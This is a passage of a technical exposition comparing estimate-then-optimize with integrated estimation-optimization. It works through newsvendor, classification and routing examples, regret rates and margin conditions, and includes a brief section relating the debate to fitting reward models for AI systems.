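# When Integrated Estimation and Optimization Beats Estimate-Then-Optimize

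## The two pipelines and how they are compared

Estimate-then-optimize (ETO) and integrated estimation-optimization (IEO) are two ways of using data to make a decision whose outcome depends on something uncertain, such as next week's demand. In both, an analyst chooses a model with adjustable parameters, sets the parameters from data, and then makes the decision that would be best if the fitted model were true. The two differ in how she sets the parameters. In ETO, she picks the values that describe the data best by some statistical criterion, usually likelihood or squared error, without considering the decision. In IEO, she picks the values whose resulting decisions would have performed best on the data she has, whether or not those values describe the data well.

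Researchers in statistics and operations research have not settled on names for the two pipelines. ETO is also called plug-in, two-stage or predict-then-optimize. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial, lists decision-focused learning, task-based learning, decision-aware learning and end-to-end learning as names for IEO and closely related methods.

### A shop that orders before it knows demand

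A shop orders stock of one product each morning, before it knows how many customers will come. Every unit left over at closing time costs it 1, and every unit it is short costs it 19 in lost profit and goodwill. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. If the shop orders w and demand turns out to be z, the day's cost is

c(w, z) = max(w − z, 0) + 19 · max(z − w, 0).

The shop's decision is the order w, which it chooses to minimize its true expected cost V(w), the average of c(w, z) over the actual distribution of demand. The shop does not know that distribution. If it did, it could find the best order w* by weighing the effect of one more unit, which wastes 1 on days when demand falls below the current order and saves 19 on days when demand exceeds it. The expected waste and saving are equal when demand exceeds the order on one day in 20, so w* is the 95th percentile of demand.

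Suppose now that the shop models demand as exponential with mean θ. Under that model the chance that demand exceeds w is e^(−w/θ), and setting this equal to 1/20 gives

w(θ) = θ · ln 20 ≈ 3.0 θ.

Each value of θ specifies a demand distribution, and the decision that the model induces is the order that would be best if that distribution were correct. The exponential distribution is a crude but recognized choice. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) uses it for total demand over a selling period, with an example in which mean demand is 50 and the best order is 69.32. That is about 50 · ln 4, which is the best order under exponential demand with this mean when a missing unit costs three times as much as a leftover one.

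Regret measures how good an order is. It is the true expected cost of the chosen order minus that of the best possible order:

R(w) = V(w) − V(w*).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero only for an order that no other order beats. If, for illustration, demand were exponential with mean 100, the expected cost of ordering w would be V(w) = w − 100 + 2000 · e^(−w/100). The lowest expected cost is about 300, at an order of about 300. A shop that ordered the average demand of 100 would pay about 736 a day, a regret of 436. Orders of 250 and 350 would carry regrets of only about 15 and 11, because the cost curve is flat near its bottom and small errors in the order add much less to the cost than large ones.

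A model class (here, all exponential distributions) is well-specified if some value of θ gives exactly the true distribution, and misspecified if none does. Even a badly misspecified class may contain a good decision. If demand is spread evenly between 80 and 120 units, for example, no exponential distribution comes close to matching it. The right order is the 95th percentile, 118 units, and the exponential with a mean of 39.4 induces that order, even though actual demand never falls below 80.

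Hence the need for one more benchmark, the best in class: the lowest true cost that any member of the model class can reach through the decision it induces. Write θ* for the parameter that reaches it. The regret of any fitted model then splits into two parts:

R(w(θ)) = [V(w(θ)) − V(w(θ*))] + [V(w(θ*)) − V(w*)].

A better way of choosing θ can shrink the first bracket, but only a different model class can shrink the second. For the shop with one product, the second bracket is always zero because θ · ln 20 can take any positive value, so the exponential class can produce any order.

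### Three uses of the same records

The shop has records of demand on n past days, z₁ to zₙ, including demand from customers it had to turn away. Besides ETO and IEO, it can use sample average approximation (SAA), which needs no model of demand and chooses the order that would have had the lowest average cost over the recorded days. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare the three methods in essentially the following form, where p(z; θ) is the probability density that the model assigns to demand z.

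| Method | Fitting step | Order placed | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | the θ that maximizes (1/n) Σ log p(zᵢ; θ) | w(θ) for that θ | average recorded demand × ln 20 |
| IEO | the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σ c(w(θ), zᵢ) | w(θ) for that θ | 95th percentile of the records |
| SAA | the w that minimizes (1/n) Σ c(w, zᵢ) | that w | 95th percentile of the records |

The entries in the last column each take a line or two to derive. For ETO, the average log-likelihood of an exponential with mean θ is −ln θ − m/θ, where m is the average recorded demand, and it peaks at θ = m. SAA balances waste and shortage over the recorded demands in the same way that the best order balances them over the true distribution. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (Besbes and Mouchtaki, 2021) gives the general rule that if the best order is the q-th quantile of demand, the SAA order is the k-th lowest of the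 n recorded demands, where k is qn rounded up.

For IEO, the shop searches over θ instead of over w. But every positive order corresponds to exactly one θ, so the search covers the same orders and ends at the same one. The exponential model therefore has no effect on the chosen order and only determines which θ corresponds to it.

Suppose a shop's demand averaged 100 over 50 days, and the 48th smallest daily figure was 270. The shop orders 300 under ETO and 270 under both SAA and IEO. The mean fitted by IEO is about 90, rather than the recorded 100, because IEO fits the parameter to produce the right order, and the parameter need not keep its ordinary meaning.

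If demand on ten middling days in the same record had been 50 units lower, the average would have dropped by 10 and the ETO order by about 30, but the 48th smallest figure, which sets the IEO order, would not have changed. ETO uses demand on every day to estimate how high demand can go on busy days, whereas IEO depends almost entirely on how many days had demand above the order and how many had demand below it. Whether quiet days should affect the estimate for busy ones depends on whether demand really follows the exponential distribution that links them, and most of the disagreement over ETO and IEO is about this question in some form.

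### Where IEO and SAA part

IEO and SAA coincide only when parameters and decisions match one to one, so they can differ when several decisions share a parameter. Elmachtoub and colleagues use a newsvendor with several products, where demand for product j is normal with mean jθ and a standard deviation σⱼ that the shop takes as given. At the costs above, the best order for product j under this model is jθ + 1.645σⱼ. If a shop with five products uses SAA, it chooses each order separately from that product's records. If it uses IEO, it chooses only θ, which sets all five orders, so ordering one more unit of product 1 means ordering five more of product 5.

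If the products really are tied to each other in that way, the tie pools information across them. If they are not, there may be no θ that gets all five orders right. In that case, the best orders the model can produce cost more than the best possible orders, so the second bracket in the split above is positive, and IEO cannot reduce it. SAA has no such bracket because it is not restricted to the model's orders.

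Context separates the methods more sharply. Suppose that the shop sees a weather forecast x before it orders. What it needs is now a rule π that assigns an order to every possible forecast, and SAA in its plain form breaks down. With no restriction on the rule, the shop can "order" on each recorded day exactly what its customers wanted that day. The rule has zero cost on the records and is silent about any forecast that the shop has not yet seen. So the shop has to fix a class of rules Π in advance and pick the one with the lowest average loss on the data, a procedure that statisticians call empirical risk minimization (ERM):

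choose the π in Π that minimizes (1/n) Σ c(π(xᵢ), zᵢ).

The analyst can choose any class of rules. For the newsvendor problem, Ban and Rudin (2019) used orders that are linear in the observed features. SAA for the shop without forecasts is ERM over all constant orders. IEO is ERM over the rules that the model induces, so Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) call it "induced ERM" in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*. The terms for specification carry over, except that with context, a model class is well-specified only if a single θ gives the right distribution of demand under every forecast. This is a considerably stronger requirement than without context.

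The cost also determines what the model has to describe. In the problems that Hu and colleagues study, such as choosing a route when travel times are uncertain, the cost of a decision is linear in the unknown quantities. The expected cost of a route then depends only on the mean travel time of each road, so the model can be just a regression function that predicts those means from the context, and ETO can fit it by ordinary least squares. The shop needs to know more than the mean, because its best order is far out in the upper tail, and two distributions with the same mean can require very different orders.

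### What counts as winning, and who expects which to win

The regret of any method is random because the records are a random sample. A shop with a lucky sample orders well by almost any method. Hu and colleagues average the regret over possible samples and new contexts and study how fast that average shrinks as n grows. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) instead compare methods by stochastic dominance, where one method dominates another if, for every level of regret, its chance of exceeding that level is no higher. This standard is demanding because the dominant method must do at least as well on both average regret and the risk of very large regret.

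Some researchers favor estimating first. Audibert and Tsybakov argued in 2007 that, when sorting cases into two classes, estimating probabilities and then applying a cut-off can learn very fast. Hu, Kallus and Mao, partly inspired by that work, make the case for estimate-then-optimize (ETO) in linear problems. They add that a manager can inspect and overrule a prediction more easily than a bare instruction.

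The integrated pipeline fits the model to the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed scoring a prediction by the extra cost of acting on it, which they called the "smart predict-then-optimize" loss, and Donti, Amos and Kolter showed how to train models on such costs with gradient methods. Liu gives a small example in which a driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost varies with an observed feature. All she needs from a model is the feature value at which the second road's expected cost crosses 1. The straight line that best fits the cost data puts this value near 4, but the true value is near 1. A line that fits visibly worse puts the crossing in the right place, so she would choose the right road nearly every time.

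The remaining view is that the better pipeline depends on the model's error. It comes mainly from a group at Columbia University around Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan. Their 2023 paper treats well-specified and misspecified models as two separate cases. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this earlier division because it makes the ranking flip abruptly at the slightest error in the model, and takes the amount of error into account. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds the direction of the error, because some errors matter to the decision and others barely affect it.

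### Why the question matters for reward models

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's outputs. Developers fit it to human judgments, typically people's choices between two responses, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure has the form of estimate-then-optimize (ETO), where the estimation step is fitting the reward model, usually by maximum likelihood, the optimization step is training the system, and the "decision" is how the trained system behaves.

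Lan and colleagues remark that a model class containing the truth is "rarely seen in reality". This is even more true of reward models, because nobody believes that a formula for how people choose between two texts captures everything people value. If even slight misspecification were enough to favour IEO, developers should be changing what they train reward models for. If the error has to be large or point in a harmful direction, their effort may be better spent on collecting more judgments and modelling them more carefully.

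The comparison with the shop has a weakness, though. The shop knows its cost function and can calculate what any order would have cost on any recorded day, and both IEO and SAA rely on that. A developer has no equivalent of the cost function, because that is what the reward model is supposed to supply. The developer has only people's judgments about the responses they compared, and no record of what any other response was worth.

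## Classification: estimating probabilities against minimizing errors directly

Classification, or predicting which of two classes a case belongs to, is about the simplest decision problem that still leaves something to estimate. Suppose the shop sees a forecast x each evening and has to decide whether to call in an extra assistant for the next day. It should call her if the day will be busy (y = 1) and not if it will be quiet (y = 0). A mistake in either direction costs 1, so the shop's expected cost is its error rate. A classifier is a rule π that assigns 0 or 1 to every x.

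All the shop needs to know is the probability of a busy day under each forecast,

η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

The best rule π* predicts 1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. A plug-in classifier is ETO applied to this problem. The shop estimates η from its records and predicts 1 where the estimate η̂(x) is at least 1/2. ERM, which includes IEO as before, picks the rule in its class that makes the fewest errors on the records.

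### What a wrong probability costs

Under forecast x, the answer 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and the answer 0 is wrong with probability η(x). Giving the worse answer instead of the better one therefore adds |2η(x) − 1| to the chance of an error. A rule pays this amount wherever its answer differs from that of π*, and nothing anywhere else, so its regret is

R(π) = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{π(X) ≠ π*(X)} ],

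where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. In classification, regret usually goes by the name of excess error or excess risk.

If the true probability of a busy day is 0.9 and the shop estimates 0.6, it still makes the right prediction, because both numbers are above 1/2. If the true probability is 0.51 and the shop estimates 0.49, it makes the wrong prediction, but this raises its probability of error by only 0.02, from 0.49 to 0.51. An estimate can change the prediction at x only if its error is at least as large as the distance from η(x) to 1/2, so moderate errors in η̂ are harmless when η(x) is far from 1/2. When η(x) is close to 1/2, small errors can change the prediction, but the probability of error rises only slightly.

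The traditional bound on the regret of a plug-in rule, 2E|η̂(X) − η(X)|, counts every error in η̂, including errors that don't change the predicted class. Under the usual smoothness assumptions, it gives rates slower than n^(−1/2), and Yang showed in 1999 that no better rate is possible without further assumptions. These results made some statisticians pessimistic about plug-in rules.

### The margin condition

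The missing assumption concerns how often the two answers are nearly tied. The margin condition requires constants C > 0 and α ≥ 0 such that, for every t > 0,

P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^α.

The left side is the share of cases in which η is within t of 1/2, excluding exact ties, where either answer is equally good. When α = 0, the condition rules nothing out, and a larger α requires near-ties to be rarer.

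In an easy example, x is a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η(x) = x. The share of days on which η is within t of 1/2 is 2t, so the condition holds with α = 1. In a harder example, the scores are the same but η(x) = 1/2 + 4(x − 1/2)³. This curve also rises from 0 to 1 and crosses 1/2 at the midpoint, but it is almost flat there. The share of days on which η is within t of 1/2 is now 2(t/4)^(1/3), which gives α = 1/3. The chance of a busy day is within one percentage point of 50% on 2% of days in the easy example and on 27% of days in the hard one. In both examples, the best rule is to call the assistant if x is above 1/2.

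### Two conjectures and their refutation

Under the margin condition, statisticians first proved fast rates, meaning rates better than n^(−1/2), for ERM. They assumed that the boundary of the region where π* equals 1 is not too complicated, and measured its complexity by a number ρ between 0 and 1. Suitable versions of ERM then have regret of order n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)). This rate is close to n^(−1) when α is large and ρ is small, but never faster. Because only slow rates were known for plug-in rules, these results suggested two conjectures: that no method can converge faster than n^(−1), and that plug-in rules generally converge more slowly than ERM.

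Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, showed that both conjectures are false. They assume that η is β-smooth, which means that near any point a Taylor polynomial approximates η with an error of at most a constant times the distance to the power β. They also make what they call the strong density assumption: wherever the d features can occur at all, their density lies between two positive constants, and the region where they occur has no thin spikes. The shop then has a reasonable number of records near every forecast it may see. To estimate η(x), it fits a polynomial to the records near x by weighted least squares. The resulting plug-in rule has regret of order

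n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

The proof is easiest to follow if we first assume that the estimate is within δ of η at every x. The rule can then go wrong only where η is within δ of 1/2. By the margin condition, at most a fraction C·δ^α of cases fall there, and in each the rule errs with probability at most 2δ higher than the best rule does. Multiplying these two bounds gives a regret of at most 2C·δ^(1+α).

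In practice η̂ will sometimes miss by more than δ. Audibert and Tsybakov therefore use the fact that, for their estimator, large misses are exponentially unlikely:

P(|η̂(x) − η(x)| ≥ δ) ≤ C₁ · exp(−C₂ · n^(2β/(2β+d)) · δ²).

They set δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)), roughly the typical error in estimating η, and sort the points into layers by the distance of η from 1/2: up to δ, from δ to 2δ, from 2δ to 4δ, and so on. From one layer to the next, the bound on the share of points grows by a factor of 2^α and the largest possible loss from a mistake doubles. But the chance of a mistake falls fast enough that the total expected loss over all layers is at most a constant times δ^(1+α). Substituting the value of δ gives the rate above.

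With two features, β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is 2 · 2/(4 + 2) = 2/3, whereas without the margin condition it would be 1/3. If the shop went from a thousand records to a million, the bound on its regret would fall by a factor of 100 with the condition and by a factor of 10 without it. An analyst who controlled only the mean squared error of η̂, as earlier work had done, would get an exponent of 4/9 from the same assumptions. So part of the poor reputation of plug-in rules came from the way statisticians had analysed them. The number of features still matters a great deal, since the exponent drops from 2/3 to 2/7 with ten features instead of two.

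### When the rate beats 1/n

The plug-in rate is faster than n^(−1) when β(1 + α) exceeds 2β + d, that is, when

(α − 1)β > d.

The journal version of the paper mistakenly gives the condition as αβ > d. With one feature (d = 1), β = 2 and α = 1, αβ exceeds d, but the exponent is only 0.8. The 2005 preprint, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, gives the correct inequality.

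The condition requires α above 1, which is impossible if η is smooth and crosses 1/2. Because its slope is limited, η needs a strip of width at least proportional to t to get from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t. Under the strong density assumption, a share of cases at least proportional to t falls in that strip, so α is at most 1. Audibert and Tsybakov state more generally that if α · min(1, β) is greater than 1, η cannot cross 1/2 in the interior of the region where the features occur. Any problem with a rate faster than n^(−1) satisfies this inequality, so none has an ordinary decision boundary running through its data.

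The remaining cases are rather special. In the paper's example, the features are spread evenly over a ball and η(x) = 1/2 − c‖x‖², which equals 1/2 at the centre and is lower everywhere else. Here α = d/2, and since the function is as smooth as one likes, the rate can be faster than n^(−1) with three or more features. But the best answer is 0 at every point except the centre, so a shop that never called the assistant would have no regret.

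A more natural case is one in which η is always either exactly 1/2 or at least some fixed distance t₀ from it, which corresponds to α = ∞. If η is also smooth, the features that call for one answer will typically be separated from those that call for the other by a region containing no cases. The plug-in rule then chooses the worse answer only if its estimate of η is off by more than t₀. The probability of such an error falls exponentially in n, and so does the regret. This refutes the first conjecture, but only for problems in which the cases fall into well-separated groups.

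In their abstract, Audibert and Tsybakov say that the rates they obtain "cannot be improved". They prove this under the strong density assumption when αβ ≤ d. For any method, some distribution that meets the assumptions gives regret of at least a constant times the plug-in rate. All the rates in this range are slower than n^(−1), so the lower bound does not cover super-fast rates. The numerical case with two features is just inside the range, at αβ = d = 2.

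The exponent also depends on the strong density assumption. If the density of the features may fall towards zero, the shop has hardly any records for some forecasts, and the best possible exponent becomes β(1 + α)/((2 + α)β + d). In the numerical case it drops from 2/3 to 1/2, and it never exceeds 1, whatever the values of α and β.

### Smooth probabilities or simple boundaries

These results do not show that plug-in rules are better than ERM in general. The plug-in results assume a smooth η without restricting the boundary, while the ERM results assume a simple boundary without restricting η, and neither assumption implies the other.

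Suppose that the chance of a busy day is 0.2 for scores below some unknown cut-off and 0.8 above it, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. There are no near-ties, so α = ∞. The boundary is a single point, so ERM only has to choose a cut-off. No method can place the cut-off more precisely than the gap between neighbouring records, about 1/n, so regret cannot shrink faster than about 1/n. The exponential rate does not apply because it requires a smooth η, and this η jumps at the cut-off. If no scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6 and the cut-off lay in that gap, its exact position would not matter, and the shop would only need to learn the right answer on each side. Conversely, a smooth η can stay close to 1/2 and cross it many times, which makes the boundary too intricate for any simple class of rules, although mistakes near it would add little to regret.

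Massart and Nédélec showed that even with α = ∞ and a very simple class of boundaries, the best achievable rate is of order (log n)/n. This limit applies to any procedure, including ERM, when the guarantee rests only on an assumption about the boundary. Audibert and Tsybakov write that the type of assumption matters more than the type of procedure, and they support this with a hybrid procedure. It turns each candidate function η in a finite grid into a plug-in rule and keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the records. This is IEO over a grid of models, and it achieves the best possible rate when the density of the features may fall to zero.

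Their theorems do not settle whether the hybrid is slower than the ordinary plug-in rule under the strong density assumption. Hu and colleagues observe that the lower bounds show plug-in methods are optimal but do not show that ERM is suboptimal. Showing that one pipeline performs worse than the other requires comparing both on the same class of models, as Hu and colleagues do for linear problems with many possible decisions.

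### Modelling the features as well

Statisticians have a related, older debate about how much of the data to model. A generative classifier models how common each class is and how the features are distributed within it, then derives η by Bayes' rule. A discriminative classifier models η directly, or only the boundary. For normally distributed features, the standard generative method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which estimates each class's mean and a shared covariance matrix. Its usual discriminative counterpart is logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of class 1 are linear in the features but doesn't assume a distribution for the features. Both methods estimate probabilities and produce a straight boundary, so comparing them does not compare ETO with IEO, but it does show what an analyst gains from a stronger model when that model is true.

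Efron measured the gain in 1975. He assumed that the features in each class are normal with the same covariance matrix. Under this assumption, LDA and logistic regression both converge to the right boundary as the number of records n grows, and the regret of each shrinks like 1/n. The efficiency of logistic regression relative to LDA is the limit of LDA's average regret divided by that of logistic regression, and it is typically between one half and two thirds. At an efficiency of 0.64, logistic regression needs about 1.6 times as many records as LDA to do equally well.

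In *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, Lee and Wang extended the calculation to methods that estimate the boundary directly, without a probability model. The support vector machine (SVM) penalizes only records that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. A smooth variant squares the penalty. Boosting, which they reduce to its linear form, uses a penalty that grows exponentially with how badly the rule misclassifies a record. The table gives efficiencies relative to LDA for two equally common classes. Separation is the distance between the class means in standard deviations.

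| Separation | Lowest possible error | Logistic regression | Smooth SVM | SVM | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.872 | 0.974 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 0.925 | 0.762 | 0.736 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 0.678 | 0.541 | 0.343 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 0.371 | 0.290 | 0.092 |

Skipping the model reduces accuracy only slightly when the classes overlap heavily, but much more when they are far apart. LDA uses every record to estimate the means and the covariance matrix, including records far from the boundary. The other methods rely more on records near the boundary, and there are few of those when the classes are well separated. Similarly, the shop's quiet days affected its ETO order but not its IEO order.

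The smooth SVM, however, beats logistic regression in every row although it models less, so more modelling does not always bring more efficiency. Lee and Wang's explanation is that squaring the penalty makes the method resemble least-squares regression on the class labels, which in this setting is equivalent to LDA in large samples. Squaring the penalty also makes the method more sensitive to wrong labels. In simulations with 100 records, the smooth SVM did better than the ordinary SVM when few labels were wrong, but worse once Lee and Wang had flipped enough of them.

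### The reversal with more data

Efron assumed that the model is true, so his calculation cannot show what happens when it is false. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, dropped this assumption. Their generative method is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, though real features rarely are. The discriminative method is again logistic regression, but in their formal analysis they choose its coefficients to minimize training errors. Both methods choose from the same linear rules, naive Bayes by likelihood and logistic regression by training errors, so the comparison is one of ETO with IEO.

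With unlimited data, minimizing errors directly achieves the lowest error of any linear rule. Naive Bayes also produces a linear rule, so it can do no better, and it usually does worse if its independence assumption is false. But naive Bayes may need fewer records to get close to its final error. With p features, it may need a number proportional only to log p, while minimizing errors directly may need a number proportional to p. Going from 100 features to 10,000 would then double the number of records needed for naive Bayes and multiply the number needed for direct minimization by 100.

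The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each parameter separately, by counting or averaging. The chance that any one estimate is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the number of records, so a modest increase in records is enough to keep thousands of estimates accurate at once. Small errors in the parameters then change few answers, provided that the total score naive Bayes compares with zero is seldom close to zero. This condition plays the same role as the margin condition. Ng and Jordan show that it holds if a fixed share of the features carries information about the class and the features are independent, or not too strongly dependent, within each class. The fast start is easiest to prove when the independence assumption is true, but naive Bayes then has no higher final error than logistic regression. The reversal therefore requires the assumption to be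 false, but not so badly false that naive Bayes no longer learns quickly.

The speed also depends on the independence assumption, not on generative modelling in general. Ng and Jordan point out that Efron's version of LDA estimates a full covariance matrix, which is not invertible when there are fewer records than features, so it has no comparable advantage over logistic regression on small samples.

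Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 public data sets, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones, and averaged the error at each sample size over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. As they expected, naive Bayes generally did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up and often overtook it as the number grew. In a few data sets, logistic regression never caught up. Most of these were small, and Ng and Jordan think they had too few examples for it to do so.

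## Linear decisions: faster regret rates for estimate-then-optimize

Ng and Jordan compared ETO and IEO on the same set of rules, but only for problems with two possible answers. Hu and colleagues compare them for problems with many possible decisions and find that, if the model is right, ETO's regret can shrink much faster than IEO's. They call this surprising because IEO minimizes the cost of the decision, which ETO ignores when fitting the model.

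### The problem and the two methods

A driver has to cross a city with m roads, and Y is the list of their uncertain travel times. A route is a list w with a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for every other road, so driving it takes

Yᵀw = Y₁w₁ + … + Yₘwₘ.

Before leaving, a driver choosing a route sees features x, such as the weather and recent traffic. In general, the possible decisions form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, called vertices. A linear cost is always lowest at some vertex, so it is enough to compare the vertices. In routing, each vertex is a route. Portfolio choice and shipping plans have the same form.

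With a linear cost, only the mean travel times f*(x) = E[Y | X = x] matter, and the best policy π* picks the vertex with the lowest f*(x)ᵀw for each x. An analyst who does not know f* chooses a class F of prediction functions, for example all linear functions of the features. Each f in F induces a policy π_f, which picks the vertex that would be best if f were correct. Both methods search F, using the same n records:

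- ETO chooses the f that minimizes (1/n) Σ ‖yᵢ − f(xᵢ)‖²
- IEO chooses the f that minimizes (1/n) Σ yᵢᵀπ_f(xᵢ)

ETO fits the model by least squares, while IEO performs empirical risk minimization over the policies that the candidate models induce. Doubling every predicted time changes the squared error but not the recommended routes, so the IEO score stays the same.

Classification is the special case in which Y is a single number, either −1 or 1, and w lies between −1 and 1. Regret is then twice the excess error.

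### An example with one parameter

Suppose the city has only two roads. The driver chooses w = 1 for road A or w = −1 for road B, and Y is half of A's travel time minus half of B's. Her travel time is the average of the two roads' times plus Yw, and only Yw depends on her choice. She sees a forecast x, which is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Y equals x plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ², so road A is better when x is negative and road B is better when x is positive.

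The analyst knows that the expected Y rises one for one with x, but not where it crosses zero. Under the model f_θ(x) = x − θ, with θ between −1 and 1, the analyst chooses road A when x is at most θ. The true value is θ = 0, so the model class is well-specified.

If θ is positive, the driver wrongly takes road A whenever x is between 0 and θ, and each such mistake costs her 2x. Since x has density 1/2, the regret is

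R(θ) = ∫₀^θ 2x · ½ dx = θ²/2.

By symmetry, the formula also holds for negative θ.

The least-squares estimate of θ is the average recorded x minus the average recorded Y, which equals the negative of the average noise. The estimate is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/n. ETO's expected regret is half that variance, σ²/(2n), if we ignore the rare samples that put the estimate outside the allowed range.

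The regret of IEO has no such simple formula, so Hu and colleagues simulated it. They set σ² = 1 and ran 500 replications at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On a log-log plot, a regret proportional to n^(−r) is a straight line with slope −r. The fitted slopes were −1.02 for ETO and −0.669 for IEO, which suggests rates of n^(−1) and n^(−2/3).

### Why IEO learns more slowly in the example

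When θ moves up past a recorded forecast xᵢ, the recommendation for that day switches from road B to road A, which adds 2yᵢ to the total cost on the records. IEO therefore sorts the records by forecast, keeps a running total of y, and puts θ where that total is lowest. The total does not change between two neighbouring forecasts, so every θ in that interval gives the same cost under IEO. Under ETO, these values of θ have different squared errors because each predicts a different Y. Hu and colleagues use this to illustrate how IEO ignores information in F that does not affect the policies.

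The gaps between neighbouring forecasts are only a small part of the explanation, though. Without noise, they would be the whole explanation, because IEO would narrow θ down to the gap around zero, while ETO would find θ exactly from one record. Hu and colleagues calculate that IEO's regret would then be about 4/n², which is negligible next to n^(−2/3). In the simulations with noise, taking the midpoint of the best interval instead of its left end also made little difference.

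Most of the slowness comes from noise in the running total. Compare a small positive value θ = t with the true value 0. The expected cost of t is higher by t²/2, but the two values give different recommendations only on days with a forecast between 0 and t, which is about nt/2 of the n days. Over so few days, the noise in the recorded difference, averaged over the whole sample, has a standard deviation of about σ√(2t/n). When t is small this exceeds t²/2, so the wrong value can easily have the better record. The two quantities are equal at

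t = 2σ^(2/3) · n^(−1/3).

The typical error in θ is therefore of order n^(−1/3). Regret is half the square of the error, which gives n^(−2/3).

Statisticians call this behaviour cube-root asymptotics. Crippa (2024), in *Regret Analysis in Threshold Policy Design*, derives the same two rates for programmes that treat everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, when the policymaker picks the threshold that would have worked best in an experiment. The behaviour arises because the recorded outcome jumps each time the threshold passes a person's score. Crippa also shows that replacing the jumps with a smooth curve improves the regret to n^(−4/5), under an additional smoothness assumption. So part of IEO's disadvantage comes from the jumps in its objective, and an analyst can reduce it by smoothing them while still fitting to the decision.

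For the two roads with σ = 1, cube-root theory predicts that the average regret of IEO is about 0.53 · n^(−2/3). With 1,000 records, this is about 0.0053, which ETO reaches with about 95 records. ETO needs about 9,500 records to match the regret of IEO with a million.

ETO needs so few records because, like LDA, it learns even from those far from the boundary. Under IEO, a day with a forecast of 0.9 mainly helps rule out values of θ near 0.9, which were never plausible.

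### Small errors in larger problems

The two-road example has a simple regret formula because the decision changes at only one point. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) shows that regret is also quadratic in larger linear problems, as long as the prediction error is small and the expected costs vary smoothly across cases. This is because an error of size ε changes the decision in a share of cases of order ε, and each mistake adds regret of about ε, as with plug-in classifiers when α = 1.

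Their formula also implies that an error has no effect on the choice between two competing routes if it shifts their predicted costs by the same amount. Errors in the difference between the costs matter more when near-ties between the routes are common. In simulations with a triangle, a pentagon and a cube as the sets of possible decisions, regret grew roughly as the square of the error, with exponents between 1.980 and 2.016.

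With a well-specified parametric model, least-squares errors are typically of order n^(−1/2). Regret scales with the square of these errors, so it is of order 1/n, as in the example.

### The general rates

Hu and colleagues begin with bounds that assume nothing about near-ties. For ETO, the argument takes one step. The driver picks the route that looks best under the estimate f̂, so the route can be worse than the best one only because of errors in f̂. If no decision has length greater than B, then

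regret ≤ 2B · E‖f̂(X) − f*(X)‖.

This bound is the counterpart of the traditional one for plug-in classifiers. With least squares, its right side shrinks like n^(−1/2). For IEO, the average cost of every induced policy on the data is within order n^(−1/2) of its expected cost, so the policy with the lowest average cost is worse than the best induced policy by at most order n^(−1/2). Both bounds grow with the square root of the complexity of F, which is at most dm for linear functions of d features. The two rates are the same up to logarithmic factors.

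The methods separate once near-ties are limited. Let Δ(x) be the gap in expected cost between the best vertex and the second best, meaning the cheapest vertex that is not itself optimal. For the driver, Δ(x) is the expected time she loses by taking the second-fastest route. The margin condition for classification carries over, with this gap in place of the distance from η to 1/2:

P(0 < Δ(X) ≤ δ) ≤ (γδ/B)^α for every δ > 0,

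where γ is a constant. In the two-road example the gap is 2|x|, which is at most δ on a share δ/2 of days, so α = 1. This is also the usual value when the features have a bounded density and f* is linear. For α = 2, forecasts close to the switching point would have to be unusually rare, for example if the density of x were |x| instead of 1/2.

Under this condition, if exact ties have probability zero, the regret of IEO is at most of order n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), again up to logarithmic factors. For ETO with a parametric model, the rate is n^(−(1+α)/2).

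| α | Rate of IEO | Rate of parametric ETO | Fall in IEO's bound with 100 times the data | Fall in ETO's bound with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) | 22-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/2) | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |

The row for α = 1 matches the slopes in the simulation. As α grows, the IEO exponent approaches 1 without reaching it, while the ETO exponent increases without bound.

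The proof for ETO uses the same layers as Audibert and Tsybakov's and again gives regret of order δ^(1+α). The typical prediction error δ is now of order n^(−1/2).

The argument for IEO generalizes the one about the running total. Under the margin condition, a policy with regret r can differ from π* in at most a share of order r^(α/(1+α)) of cases, because mistakes in more cases would have to include some large ones. The noise in the recorded difference between the two policies is therefore of order √(r^(α/(1+α))/n). The worse policy can plausibly have the better record only if r is no larger than this noise, which means r is at most of order n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).

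### The recovery assumption

ETO needs one more condition for its fast rate. Least squares guarantees a small prediction error on average over x, but the proof needs a small error at nearly every x, including the places where two routes are almost tied. Hu and colleagues therefore assume that there is a constant κ such that, for every f in F and almost every x,

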